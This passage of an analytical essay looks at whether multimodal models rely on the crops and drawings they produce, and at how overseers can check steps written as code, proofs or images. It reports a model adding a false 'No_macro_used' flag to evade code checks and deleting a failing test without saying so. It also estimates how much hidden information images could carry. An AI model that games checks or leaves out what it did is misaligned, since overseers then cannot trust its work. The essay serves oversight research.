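3. For *N* pictures it writes *N* + 1 passages, one before the first picture and one after each.
4. If any passage is missing, the software rejects the solution and runs the writer again.

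The instructions require the writer to describe the pictures as views that it generates, never as "provided" or "given". The writer must explain why it needs each picture before the picture appears, and it must not hint at the answer along the way. For some questions about another person's point of view, it must also explain why the outside camera isn't enough to judge the answer.

A model trained on these solutions may write that it will draw an overhead view because the layout is unclear. It learned to write such sentences from examples in which someone chose the picture first and the writer added a reason later, so the stated reason is weak evidence of why the model drew the view.

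The picture could still have some effect. Unlike the writer, the trained model doesn't have the answer, and it generates the picture with its own sentence already in context. Gu and colleagues put each picture before the text that uses it, to enforce what they call the "intended causal order", but this doesn't guarantee that the later text depends on the picture. To find out, researchers need intervention tests that change or remove the picture.

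Statements about what a picture contains are easier to check than statements about why the model made it. If the model writes that an overlay shows four cups, a reader can count them. But the restoration examples could make even these descriptions less reliable. When the writer described a damaged image, it had also seen the undamaged original and a caption for it, so its description could include details that weren't visible in the damaged version. A model that imitates such descriptions may learn to report things it can't see.

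Similar problems can arise when models draw with code. Lin and colleagues instructed Gemini 3 to state the "design intent" of every SVG drawing. A model that imitates these examples learns to explain each drawing, whether or not the explanation had anything to do with the design choices.

### What a drawing can hold

Drawings are most useful when many spatial relations matter at once. A floor plan with ten pieces of furniture shows the direction and distance between all 45 pairs. A written description would have to list these relations one by one, or give coordinates and leave the model to calculate them. A drawing can also show something the model would otherwise have to deduce. Su and colleagues give the example of an extra line in a geometry diagram, which can reveal a right angle.

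A model can write that a chair is to the left of a table without specifying exactly where, but to draw the chair on a floor plan, it has to choose an exact position, even if it has no information about that position.

Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *When Visualizing is the First Step to Reasoning*, tested how much good drawings help. Their benchmark, MIRA, has 546 problems that people would typically solve by sketching, along with 936 intermediate drawings that the researchers prepared. Models answered each problem directly, then after reasoning in prose, and finally with the drawings supplied as well. GPT-5's results varied a great deal by subject:

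| GPT-5 on MIRA (%) | Direct answer | Prose | Prose and supplied drawings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | 14.5 | 14.4 | 15.6 |
| Physics | 29.9 | 22.2 | 53.7 |
| Puzzles | 10.8 | 15.7 | 19.9 |
| Causal transformations | 17.9 | 19.3 | 28.6 |
| All problems | 16.5 | 17.2 | 25.9 |

Across all models and tasks, the drawings raised accuracy by an average of 33.7%. This is a relative gain on very low scores, equivalent to going from 12% to 16%. GPT-5 improved most in physics, where a diagram of the forces on an object can show which way it will move. Drawings sometimes lowered scores, as when Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 17.2% to 10.1% on causal transformations.

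People supplied the drawings in MIRA, so it doesn't test whether models can make useful ones. The drawings may also contain part of the solution. In one type of problem, a die rolls across a board and the model has to add up the faces that land downwards. Suppose a die has 1 on top, 2 facing you and 3 on the right, and it rolls right, then away from you, then right again. The faces that land downwards are 3, 5 and 1, for a total of 9. If a drawing shows the die after each roll, the model can read the faces and add them up without working out the rolls.

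Zhou and colleagues partly address this objection, because they also wrote text prompts to match the drawings, and these helped much less than the drawings. But a compact notation can sometimes replace a picture, as the die shows. Opposite faces always add up to 7, so the top, front and right faces describe the die completely. The three rolls take it from (1, 2, 3) to (4, 2, 1), (2, 3, 1) and (6, 3, 2), and subtracting the first number from 7 gives the face underneath. A short program could follow thousands of rolls this way without drawing anything.

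Even with correct drawings, GPT-5 got about three-quarters of MIRA's problems wrong. BAGEL gained even less from a correct picture. Before any ThinkMorph training, it scored 47.4% on 500 spatial questions when it reasoned in prose and 41.2% when Gu and colleagues forced it to generate a picture first. Replacing its picture with a correct one raised the score only to 42.0%.

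## Do models use the images they produce while reasoning?

A model can crop a photo, write about the crop and give the right answer even if the crop made no difference. The original photo is still in the context window, and the model may have reached its answer before it requested the crop. The transcript looks the same whether or not the crop mattered, so researchers run intervention tests, in which they replace the crop or drawing with a wrong one. In three such studies, the effect ranged from none to the loss of nearly all of a model's correct answers on one benchmark.

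### Wrong crops and wrong words

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, tested DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner, two open models trained with reinforcement learning to zoom in on parts of a photo. In responses where the model had cropped the photo, they altered one part of the record and had the model give its final answer again.

In one version, they replaced each crop with a region that barely overlapped it and left the text unchanged. In the other, they kept the crops and had GPT-4o insert a mistake in the text that pointed to one of the wrong options. For example, if the model had written that a cart was green, GPT-4o might change green to black throughout. The questions came from V\* and from HR-Bench, a set of questions about very high-resolution photos. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

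| | DeepEyes, wrong text | DeepEyes, wrong crops | Pixel Reasoner, wrong text | Pixel Reasoner, wrong crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V\* | −13.09 | −1.05 | −8.20 | −1.64 |
| HR-Bench 4K | −13.25 | −0.75 | −4.51 | −0.14 |
| HR-Bench 8K | −9.00 | +0.12 | −3.16 | −0.55 |

All six drops caused by wrong text were statistically significant, but none of the changes caused by wrong crops were. On V\*, swapping the crops reduced DeepEyes's correct answers by a net two out of 191 questions. Replacing the crops with random noise made just as little difference.

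The two alterations aren't equally strong, though. The altered text names a specific wrong answer, while a wrong crop usually shows something irrelevant. A crop showing a black cart would be a fairer match for text that calls the cart black. When only the crop is swapped, the text may also still describe what the model saw in the real one, and that information can still reach the answer. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, considered a similar design for their own experiments and rejected it for this reason.

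Liu and colleagues also checked whether the crops contained the answer. They gave GPT-4o only the crops and their positions and asked it the original question. On V\*, it answered 59.4% of questions correctly from DeepEyes's crops and 41.0% from Pixel Reasoner's, while the two models themselves had answered 89.0% and 87.4% correctly. The gap was widest for questions about the relative positions of two objects. DeepEyes got 86.8% of these right, but GPT-4o got only 19.4% right from DeepEyes's crops. For most of those questions, DeepEyes must have relied on the full photo or guessed.

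### Replacing crops while the model works

Wang and colleagues set out the possible influences on an answer in a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows mark what can affect what. *I* is the image, *Q* the question, *T* the model's request for a crop, *O* the crop that comes back (the observation), and *Y* the answer. The graph has three routes to the answer:

- (*I*, *Q*) → *Y*: the model answers from the original image and the question.
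- *T* → *O* → *Y*: the request produces a crop, and what the crop shows affects the answer.
- *T* → *Y*: making the request affects the answer, whatever comes back. A model that has guessed that a glove is rubber might become surer of it just by writing that it will zoom in to check.

People who read a transcript with a crop in it tend to assume the route through *O*. To test that assumption, Wang and colleagues ran six open models on five benchmarks of fine visual detail. They first compared each model's accuracy with and without cropping. They then let the models crop, but always returned a region of the same size from elsewhere in the picture. Unlike in Liu and colleagues' test, the models wrote new text after each wrong crop and could ask for another, up to 12 calls. The results for V\* are in percent.

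| Model | No cropping | Real crops | Random crops | Runs that hit the call limit (random crops) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.8 | 0 |
| Thyme | 80.2 | 83.2 | 82.2 | 0 |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.7 | 0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0 | 86.4 | 38.2 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2 | 91.1 | 30.4 | 59.2 |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3 | 87.8 | 23.6 | 84.8 |

DeepEyes scored almost the same in all three conditions. This agrees with what Liu and colleagues found, and leftover text can't explain it. Thyme's drop of only 1.0 point is weaker evidence, because Thyme cropped an average of 0.1 times per question. Even if every wrong crop had ruined an answer, its score could have fallen by only about 10 points.

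Mini-o3, which isn't an OpenAI model, scored 64.2 points lower on V\*, and its score on VisualProbe, another of the five benchmarks, fell from 55.0% to 2.4%. It often detected that a crop didn't show what it had requested and tried again, so its average number of calls on V\* rose from 2.1 to 9.1 per question. Most of its runs reached the limit without an answer and counted as wrong. One example question was what a glove is made of. When a random crop missed the glove, Mini-o3 wrote that the crop seemed to have missed it and chose another region. DeepEyes received pure noise in place of the same glove, wrote that the glove was "indeed made of a flexible material", and answered.

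Wang and colleagues repeated the test, but when a model reached the call limit, they told it that it had no calls left and made it answer at once. This separated the effect of running out of calls from the effect of the wrong pictures. Qwen3-VL-8B's score rose from 30.4% to 73.0%, and Qwen3-VL-4B's from 38.2% to 69.6%, so about two-thirds of their losses came from never answering. Mini-o3 recovered only to 36.6%, 51.2 points below its score with real crops.

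Wang and colleagues attribute the remaining losses partly to missing useful evidence. But most of Mini-o3's loss must have another cause. It scored 82.3% with no crops at all, and real crops add only 5.5 points, so withholding them can't explain a 51-point drop. The wrong crops, or the long run of failed attempts they caused, evidently made it harder for the model to use information in the original photo. Both Qwen models also scored lower with random crops and a forced answer than with no crops.

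An obviously broken crop can lower a model's score less than a random crop does. When the tool returned a plain black rectangle, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 61.8%, about twice its score with random crops. In the glove example, it apologized for a technical problem and answered from the original photo. Wang and colleagues suggest that believable pictures mislead the model but blank ones don't. That can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-VL-8B scored only 28.8% with random noise, which is just as clearly broken.

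### Visual Evidence Gain

Because a wrong crop changes everything the model does afterwards, the experiment above can't isolate the effect of one picture. For that, Wang and colleagues stop the model partway, add the marker that comes before a final answer, and read the probability it gives to each option. They define the gap *g* as the probability of the correct option minus the probability of the most likely wrong one. They measure it three times: before the crop (*g*₀), after the real crop (*g*₁), and after a random crop in its place (*g*₂), averaged over three random crops. The Visual Evidence Gain, or VEG, is

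VEG = (*g*₁ − *g*₀) − (*g*₂ − *g*₀)

Suppose the correct answer to the glove question is rubber and the model gives these probabilities:

| | Rubber | Most likely wrong option | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crop | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| After the real crop | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| After a random crop | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

The real crop widens the gap by 0.50. A random crop widens it by 0.10, and because that crop is unrelated to the glove, the 0.10 comes from cropping itself (the *T* → *Y* route). The VEG is the remaining 0.40. It would be negative if the real crop pushed the model towards a wrong answer more than a random crop did.

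Wang and colleagues report these averages for three models on V\*:

| | DeepEyes | Mini-o3 | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in gap, real crop | 0.412 | 0.113 | 0.200 |
| Change in gap, random crop | 0.359 | 0.051 | 0.001 |
| VEG | 0.053 | 0.063 | 0.198 |
| Calls with almost no VEG (within 0.01 of zero) | 81% | 29% | 56% |
| Calls with substantial VEG (more than 0.1 from zero) | 13% | 34% | 29% |

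Cropping made DeepEyes much more confident in the correct answer, but random crops raised its confidence nearly as much as the real ones. For Qwen3-VL-8B, random crops had no effect on average, so the whole gain came from what the real crops showed.

Random crops lowered Mini-o3's score by 64 points and didn't lower DeepEyes's, yet the two models have similar average VEG. Mini-o3 has more calls with a substantial effect, but the similar averages support the view that most of its collapse was a reaction to a tool that kept failing.

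Many of Qwen3-VL-8B's crops had no effect because the model was already confident. In 64% of its calls, the gap was above 0.95 before the crop arrived, leaving almost no room for improvement. VEG was about zero for those calls and averaged 0.55 for the rest. In runs that ended with a wrong answer, VEG averaged −0.20, so the chosen crops had misled the model.

### Calling without looking, looking without planning

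Wang and colleagues use these measurements to sort runs into three groups. In Calling Without Looking, the model crops even though the gap already exceeds 0.95, or none of its crops raises VEG to 0.01. In Looking Without Planning, at least one crop helps, but the model keeps cropping after it is sure of the right answer, or uses up all its calls. Runs with neither problem count as calibrated. The table gives each group's share of runs on V\* and, in brackets, how many points the group contributes to the model's advantage over answering without crops.

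| Model | No crops | Calling Without Looking | Calibrated | Looking Without Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 19.4% (0.0) | 72.8% (−0.5) | 7.9% (+0.5) | 0.0% (0.0) |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 13.1% (−0.2) | 58.6% (+2.0) | 24.1% (+3.5) | 4.2% (−0.9) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.2% (−0.5) | 70.7% (−0.2) | 20.9% (+7.6) | 3.1% (−0.1) |
| Mini-o3 | 10.5% (−0.3) | 34.6% (+1.9) | 45.0% (+3.3) | 9.9% (+0.6) |

Cropping raises Qwen3-VL-8B's benchmark score by 6.9 points, and the entire gain comes from calibrated runs, which make up about a fifth of the total. Wang and colleagues call this the illusion of visual tool-use, because the benchmark score makes cropping look more broadly helpful than it is.

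Part of this result follows from the definitions. VEG measures movement towards the correct answer, and a run counts as calibrated only if at least one crop produced such movement, so the gains had to appear in that group. The rule also misclassifies runs in which one crop pushes the model strongly towards a wrong answer and no other crop helps. These runs fall under Calling Without Looking, although the crop clearly affected the answer.

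Independent evidence supports the general picture. In about 58% of the runs that Wang and colleagues class as Calling Without Looking, the model wrote its final answer before its first crop request, compared with about 28% of calibrated runs. Such a crop may just be a redundant check, but it can't be the basis for the answer.

Mini-o3 is the clearest example of poor planning. Its average VEG falls from 0.104 for the first crop to 0.011 for the fourth and later crops. Over a third of its crops cover less than 4% of the image, and when it fails, it often shifts the same small window by a few percent instead of cropping a different area.

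### Real drawings and corrupted drawings

DeepEyes and the other models in these tests are small and only crop images. *See2Think* (Yan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models on 1,200 problems in which a model can also highlight objects, draw lines and add labels. The problems cover flat diagrams (geometry, physics, chemistry), computer-generated 3D scenes and real-world images. The researchers removed any problem that a model could usually solve from a written description of the picture.

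Each of four models attempted every problem in four ways:

- Plain reasoning: the model reasons in prose about the original picture.
- Planned edits: the model describes edits it would like to make, but nothing carries them out.
- Real edits: image-editing software outside the model makes each edit and returns the new picture.
- Corrupted edits: the software returns a natural-looking picture in which something important to the problem is wrong, and the model isn't told.

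| Accuracy (%) | Plain reasoning | Planned edits | Real edits | Corrupted edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2 | 48.0 | 44.6 | 42.3 |
| o3 | 43.5 | 40.8 | 43.8 | 39.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.0 | 58.2 | 56.2 | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 38.7 | 37.2 | 35.7 | 34.8 |

Only o3 did better with real edits than with plain reasoning, and only by 0.3 points. GPT-5.5 lost more than 5 points. The prompts may have contributed to this. The real-edit prompt required a visual edit in the first step whether or not the problem needed one, while the planned-edit prompt asked the model to propose an edit only when it would clearly help. The difference between real and planned edits therefore mixes the effect of the pictures with the effect of the prompt. Comparing real with corrupted edits is cleaner because both used the same prompt.

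All four models did worse with corrupted edits, by 0.9 to 4.4 points. Nearly all the loss came from the 3D scenes, where average accuracy fell from 63.6% to 50.0%. Accuracy barely changed on flat diagrams and real-world images. Yan and colleagues point out that a flat diagram already shows most of the structure a solver needs, so a model may benefit less from an edited copy.

Accuracy fell only slightly, but many individual answers changed. Corrupted edits changed the answer to 32.7% of problems for Gemini 3.5 Flash and to between 50% and 55% for the other three models. GPT-5.5 gave a different answer to 624 of the 1,200 problems but got only 28 fewer right. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs, because the study doesn't compare two runs with real edits.

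The method of corrupting pictures was also unreliable. People inspected 120 of the corrupted pictures, and only 56.7% passed every check, including whether the change was relevant to the problem and whether the picture looked plausible. Among the 68 cases that passed, accuracy fell by 8.8 points, compared with an average of about 2.5 points over the full set. This suggests the overall figures understate how much the models depend on the pictures, though a drop of 8.8 points in 68 cases is only six problems.

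### Good plans, poor pictures

Yan and colleagues had GPT-5.4 pick the most important edit in each run with real edits and score it from 0 to 1 on three measures. The four models' average scores ranged from 0.96 to 0.99 for relevance (whether the edit targeted something useful), 0.69 to 0.87 for uptake (whether the later reasoning used the new picture), and 0.59 to 0.63 for rendering (whether the picture matched the requested edit). Yan and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck comes after the model has chosen what to draw, most clearly in rendering the edit faithfully.

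GPT-5.5 solved 81 of the 100 geometry problems with plain reasoning, 46 with real edits and 55 with corrupted edits, so the supposedly faithful pictures were no better than the corrupted ones. The editing software contributes to such results, so a low rendering score doesn't measure the model alone. A model that cropped or drew with exact code would avoid some of these errors.

Better rendering might help less than the word "bottleneck" implies, because faithful pictures mostly avoided harm rather than improving answers. Yan and colleagues compared runs with planned edits to runs with real edits, counting how many answers changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong. In 3D scenes, real edits led to a net loss of 9.3 points when the picture completely failed to match the request and a net gain of 0.3 when it matched perfectly. On flat diagrams, even perfect pictures came with a small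 net loss.

Uptake didn't predict success either. Qwen3-VL-32B had the highest uptake score and the lowest accuracy. In 3D scenes, however, higher uptake did go with greater dependence on the pictures. Corrupting the pictures lowered accuracy by 15.5 points in the runs with the highest uptake score and by 3.5 points in the runs where GPT-5.4 judged that the model had ignored the picture.

### Influence and benefit

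These results are compatible because an image can affect a model's answer without improving it. Researchers test whether images help by comparing the model's accuracy with and without them, and whether images have any influence by changing them and seeing if the answers change. Mini-o3 gains 5.5 points on V\* from real crops and loses more than ten times as much from random ones. GPT-5.5 does worse with real edits than without them, and worse still when the edits are corrupted. Most of DeepEyes's crops appear neither to help it nor to affect its answers.

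Models that start from the same network can differ in how much they depend on their images. DeepEyes, Pixel Reasoner, Thyme and Mini-o3 all began as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but their developers trained them differently afterwards. Dependence also varies by task. Random crops lowered Pixel Reasoner's score by 2.1 points on V\* and by 15.1 on MME-RealWorld-Lite, another benchmark Wang and colleagues used.

### Is the reward to blame?

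Wang and colleagues suspect that outcome-only reinforcement learning is the cause. It gives a correct answer the same reward whether the model studied the crop or ignored it and happened to be right, so training doesn't favor studying the crop. Extra crops also don't lower the reward as long as the answer is correct, which could explain the poor planning. Wang and colleagues didn't train any models to test this hypothesis.

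Liu and colleagues have a slightly different suspect. According to them, the rewards for DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner encouraged the models to include crops without checking what the crops showed. A model can collect that kind of reward by cropping anything and then answering from its text. They tested this by training copies of one model with different rewards and measuring how often GPT-4o could answer V\* questions from the crops alone:

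| Reward | Crops sufficient to answer (%) |
|---|---|
| Correct answer and correct format | 28.8 |
| "Curiosity" reward, which encourages the use of crops | 7.9 |
| Liu and colleagues' reward, which also checks the crops | 75.9 |

The reward clearly affects the quality of the crops. But encouraging crops for their own sake gave the worst result, and rewarding only the answer and its format gave a better one. This fits Liu and colleagues' explanation more closely than Wang and colleagues'. The reward in the last row trains the model on nearly the same thing the test measures, so that result is less surprising than it looks.

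A crop can also contain the answer without the model using it. Liu and colleagues ran their crop-swapping test on the model in the last row but not on the other two. Wrong crops lowered its V\* score by 3.7 points, a larger drop than for DeepEyes or Pixel Reasoner and, unlike theirs, statistically significant. Errors in the text lowered it by 17.8 points. The text had far more influence than the crops, even though nearly every crop on the simpler questions contained enough information to answer them.

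Outcome-only rewards can't be the only reason models make little use of the images they produce, because Yang, Sikarwar and colleagues (2026) found the same problem without any reinforcement learning. In *How and What to Imagine?*, they trained BAGEL, the open model behind ThinkMorph, to imitate worked examples about computer-generated rooms. Each example had two overlapping views of a room, a question, a helpful picture such as a panorama, and the answer. The trained model generated plausible pictures, but leaving them out at test time barely changed its accuracy.

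Their explanation is that the two original views already contain what the model needs, so it can learn to draw the panorama and to answer from the views without learning to use the panorama in its answers. When Yang and colleagues hid half of one view while the model produced its answer, but not while it drew the panorama, the model began to rely on the panorama.

A model that crops can take the same shortcut, since the full photo stays in its context. This explains the neglect under both kinds of training, and outcome-only rewards would then matter mainly because they do nothing to prevent the shortcut. The shortcut doesn't explain why Mini-o3 and DeepEyes ended up so different. Outcome-only training can't explain the differences either, because Wang and colleagues propose it as a factor common to all the models they tested. Settling the question would require training copies of one model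 that differ only in the reward, then swapping the crops of each.

### What is missing for closed models

Nobody has published a comparable test for closed models such as o3, which edit images within a hidden chain of thought. Wang and colleagues note that o3 and o4-mini don't expose the probabilities that VEG requires or let outsiders replace an intermediate image. Liu and colleagues' comparison with altered text would also require access to the hidden reasoning.

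Yan and colleagues tested three closed models, GPT-5.5, o3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but with their own prompt and editing software. Their results show that these models respond to images that an outside program returns. A model trained with one cropping tool may treat that tool's output differently.

Outside developers could test closed models more directly by supplying the cropping tool themselves, since they would control what it returns. They could return random crops and count how often the model flags the error, tries again or answers anyway. They would need harder questions than those in V\*, where all six of Wang and colleagues' open models exceeded 80% without cropping. A model that can read the answer from the full photo may be right to ignore a wrong crop, so the informative cases are those in which the detail is too small to make out without zooming in.

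## Can each step be checked when the steps are programs or pictures?

Replacing an image crop with a wrong one can show whether the crop affected the answer, but not whether the original was the right crop to make. To judge the steps themselves, an overseer has to be able to read them. It also helps if someone can rerun a step and get the same result, if the step divides into claims that a reader can judge separately, and if it leaves little room for content that nobody would notice. Prose, code, images and tool results differ in all four respects.

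| | Can a person read it? | Can someone run it again? | Does it divide into separate claims? | What might go unnoticed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | Yes | No, though a reader can redo the reasoning | Mostly, sentence by sentence | Patterns in the choice of words |
| Code | Yes, with some training | Yes, with the same inputs and software | Mostly, line by line | False names and comments, unused lines |
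| Images | Quickly, but fine detail is easy to miss | Crops and coded drawings, yes; generated pictures, only with the same network and settings | No | Very little in a crop, possibly a lot in a generated picture |
| Tool results | Yes, if they are short enough | Only if the source hasn't changed or someone saved the data | Database records do, web pages less so | Anything in the parts that nobody opens |

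Asking a model the same question again doesn't reproduce its written reasoning, because it will probably write a different chain of thought. A model can regenerate a picture of a room, but this only confirms that the network produced the picture, not that the room looks like that.

Pictures are also hard to split into separate steps. The floor plan with ten pieces of furniture shows 45 pairwise relations at once, without marking the one the model relied on. If the model drew the plan with SVG code, a reader can at least go through the shapes line by line. Code has a similar problem when one line calls a large library. For example, a single call to an optimization solver may run millions of operations.

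### How much each medium could hold

A choice among *N* options carries at most log₂ *N* bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The number of options therefore limits how much information a model could put into each kind of step.

| What the model produces | Calculation | Upper limit (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| One token from a vocabulary of 200,000 | log₂ 200,000 | 17.6 |
| One crop of a 1024 × 1024 photo | log₂ (524,800²) | 38 |
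| A drawing made from 200 tokens of code | 200 × 17.6 | about 3,500 |
| A picture made from 1,024 image tokens, each with 8,192 possible values | 1,024 × 13 | 13,312 |
| A raw 1024 × 1024 color image | 1,024 × 1,024 × 24 | 25,165,824 |

The raw image could hold as much information as 1.4 million text tokens. But a model rarely controls every pixel. When it crops a photo, the camera has already determined the pixels, and the model chooses only where to put the four edges. There are 524,800 ways to place the left and right edges and as many for the top and bottom, so the choice of crop holds little more information than two tokens. A drawing made from code can't contain more information than the code, whatever its size in pixels. The large numbers apply only to pictures that a network generates itself.

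These figures are upper limits and don't measure how much of that capacity models use. To pass itself a hidden message in a picture, a model would have to write the message into the pixels and then read it back through its image encoder, which may discard that kind of detail. DeepEyes seems to make little use of even the visible content of its crops.

The ceilings do show where unnoticed content would fit. A person can't see a change in the lowest bit of each color value, and a 1024 × 1024 image has more than 3 million of those bits. In prose, a writer who chooses between "big" and "large" twenty times can hide only 20 bits without changing the meaning. An overseer could remove some of the hiding places by using software to round off the lowest bits of a picture before the model sees it, or to rename every variable in a program and delete the comments. The program would still give the same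 result, but the model might work less well with it, since Gao and colleagues' model did worse when its examples had single-letter variable names.

### What running a program guarantees

A chain of thought can end with an answer that its own steps don't support. *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which John has 13 Lego sets and sells them for $15 each. He buys 8 video games at $20 each and has $5 left, and the question is how many sets he still has. The model's chain of thought includes the assumption that he sold all 13, adds up some amounts of money to get $200, and gives the answer as 0. That answer would follow from the assumption, but no step connects the two. The right answer is 2, because the games and the remaining $5 add up to $165, which is the price of 11 sets.

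Lyu and colleagues split the work into two stages. In the first, which they call translation, the model turns the question into a mixture of comments and code. The comments break the question into smaller ones, note which depend on which, and cite the facts that support them. In the second stage, a solver that always gives the same output for the same input runs the code and produces the answer. For the Lego problem, the translation could look like this:

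```python
# 1. How much money did John need? (8 games at $20, $5 left)
money = 8 * 20 + 5
# 2. How many sets did he sell? (depends on 1; $15 each)
sold = money // 15
# 3. How many sets are left? (depends on 2; he had 13)
print(13 - sold)
```

Python prints 2, and the model cannot give a different answer. Lyu and colleagues therefore claim that the chain is guaranteed to explain faithfully how the answer was produced. With Codex, the method also beat ordinary chain of thought on 9 of 10 datasets, with relative gains of 6.3% on math word problems and 21.4% on questions about family relationships.

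The guarantee covers only the step from the program to the answer. A footnote in the paper disclaims any guarantee about the step from the question to the program, where the model may do most of its reasoning. In the extreme case, the model could solve the Lego problem in its activations and write `print(2)`. The answer would still come from running the program, but the program wouldn't explain how the model solved the problem.

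A false premise causes a subtler problem. In one of Lyu and colleagues' examples, a model is asked whether an apple would sink in water. It writes a density of 0.75 for the apple and 1 for water, and a logic program compares the two and returns "No". If the model had written 7.5 for the apple, the program would have returned "Yes", and the explanation would have been just as faithful. The mistake would be easier to check than in prose, though, because it would be in a single line and anyone could look up the density.

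Choices that have no correct value are harder to check. Lyu and colleagues worry about people trusting biased models that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. A program could calculate a risk score exactly from weights that the model chose. A reader would see the weights, but not whether the defendant's race influenced them.

*A Balanced Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Commonsense Abductive Logic* (2026) has a language model add missing common-sense facts to a logic problem and a solver do the deduction, so a reviewer only has to check the added facts. The researchers checked correct answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by hand. The reasoning was sound in 72% of cases when the model used prose and in 85% with the new method, which sometimes falls back on prose. When the solver produced the answer, the added facts were sound every time. Since the researchers looked only at correct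 answers, the result doesn't show how often a bad fact leads the solver to a wrong answer. *Logic-LM* (2023), which describes an earlier system of this kind, claims faithful reasoning only "as long as the problem formulation is correct".

*Moxia* (2026) describes a system that leaves even less to the model. Fixed programs solve mathematical problems and record each operation as they perform it, and separate software turns the record into prose. That software has no access to the problem and can't add a step. Of 4,780 correct answers on the test set, 4,770 came with a prose explanation, and the system labeled the other 10 as having none available. For one counting problem, the language model supplied only *n* = 7 and *k* = 3, so a reader needs to check only those numbers and whether the program suits the question. This works only for types of problem that already have a program.

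### A variable called No_macro_used

Running a program doesn't check whether its names and comments are accurate, as the "thirty 47s" example showed. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the comments in their main experiments could disagree with the code.

Anthropic found a more worrying example while training Claude Mythos Preview and included it in the model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks. The task was to be done without macros, Python or scripts. Claude wrote a script that used macros anyway, and put this line at the top:

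```python
No_macro_used=True
```

The rest of the script never used the variable, which Anthropic calls an apparent attempt to fool automated checks. The researchers also applied an activation verbalizer, which summarizes activations in English. Its description of the activations at those words included "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics". Claude's written reasoning didn't mention graders.

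Anthropic describes this as a rare phenomenon and didn't test whether the hidden reasoning about a grader caused the behavior. The verbalizer's descriptions could also be wrong. But the script alone shows that the variable's claim is false, because the macros are in the same file. Someone could also confirm that the variable does nothing by deleting the line or running a common programming tool that flags unused variables. A checker that only searched for a statement about macros might pass the script. The false claim was easy to expose in code, as long as the overseer checked what the script did instead of how the model labelled it.

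### Proofs that software can check

An interpreter runs any valid program, even if its method is unsound. A proof checker is stricter. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, rejects a proof unless every step follows by fixed rules from definitions, axioms or earlier results, so nobody has to read every line of a proof that is thousands of lines long.

Lean doesn't check whether the theorem means what its author intended. For example, it accepts this:

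```lean
example : (3 : Nat) - 5 = 0 := rfl
```

Lean accepts a proof that 3 − 5 = 0 when the numbers have type `Nat`. `Nat` stands for the natural numbers, which have no negatives, and Lean defines subtraction on them to stop at zero. The statement is true under that definition but misleading to anyone who doesn't know it. A person therefore has to read the theorem and the definitions behind it, and also check that the proof adds no axioms of its own.

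In February 2026, OpenAI presented attempts at ten research-level problems in *Our First Proof submissions* and acknowledged that their correctness was hard to establish without expert review. By August, it was releasing formal proofs alongside such results. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports solutions to, or substantial progress on, ten long-standing open problems. An internal version of Astra found the arguments, according to the announcement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. People then used the model to prepare the manuscripts, and afterwards it formalized each argument in Lean. OpenAI also published the model's narration of its thinking for each solution.

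That release gives three accounts of each result, and Lean has checked one of them. The manuscript could contain a mistake that the formal proof avoids, or its claim could be broader than the formal theorem. For example, one of the ten results is a new upper bound on how densely spheres can pack in high dimensions. If the Lean theorem covered only packings whose centers form a regular lattice, Lean would accept a correct proof of it, but the manuscript's claim would remain unproved because irregular packings might be denser. An expert could catch this by reading the theorem, without following the proof.

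The narration is the least certain of the three. A proof's validity doesn't depend on how the model found it, so passing Lean's check is no evidence that the model described its search accurately. This hardly matters to mathematicians, but it matters more to an overseer who wants to learn how the model reasons.

### What counts as a step

Most steps can't be checked by a tool like Lean, so developers have people or models grade them. In text, a step is usually a sentence or a line, such as "47 × 6 is 282". A process reward model reads the steps in order and scores each one. *CodeV* (Hou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) credits *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman and colleagues, 2023) with showing that scoring each step can work much better than judging final answers alone. In the bakery problem, where the model subtracted six returned loaves instead of adding them, grading each step would identify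 the subtraction as the mistake, while grading the final answer would show only that 62 was wrong.

With code, a grader can use tests and execution traces. A test runs part of a program on an input for which someone knows the right output. The earlier invoice script could have one like this:

```python
def late_invoices(rows):
    return [r for r in rows if r.get("days_late", 0) > 30]

assert len(late_invoices([{"days_late": 45}, {"days_late": 30}])) == 1
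```

The last line stops the program unless exactly one of the two invoices counts as late. The check passes, which confirms that an invoice paid exactly 30 days late doesn't count. An execution trace instead records the values of the variables as the program runs on the real data. Here it would show 500 records going into the function and 37 coming out.

Neither method is sure to catch the flaw in this script, which treats a missing value as 0. The test would catch it only if its author included an invoice with no `days_late`. The trace contains the 20 incomplete records, but someone has to look for them. Still, the trace shows whether the filter ran correctly, so a grader can concentrate on whether it was the right filter.

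Tests are also less useful if the model can change them. Anthropic told Claude Mythos Preview to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test that had been passing. Claude deleted the file containing that test, on the grounds that deleting isn't modifying and that the test was out of date anyway. It then correctly reported that all five tests passed, but didn't mention the deletion. A grader that checked only those five would have given it full marks. Running a separate copy of the tests, or comparing the list of files before and after, would have revealed the problem.

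An image step has more parts. Yan and colleagues record each step as a written thought, an action with an operation and coordinates, and the resulting picture. They score relevance, rendering and uptake, each of which needs a different check. Only rendering can be checked mainly by comparing the picture with the request.

### Grading steps that contain pictures

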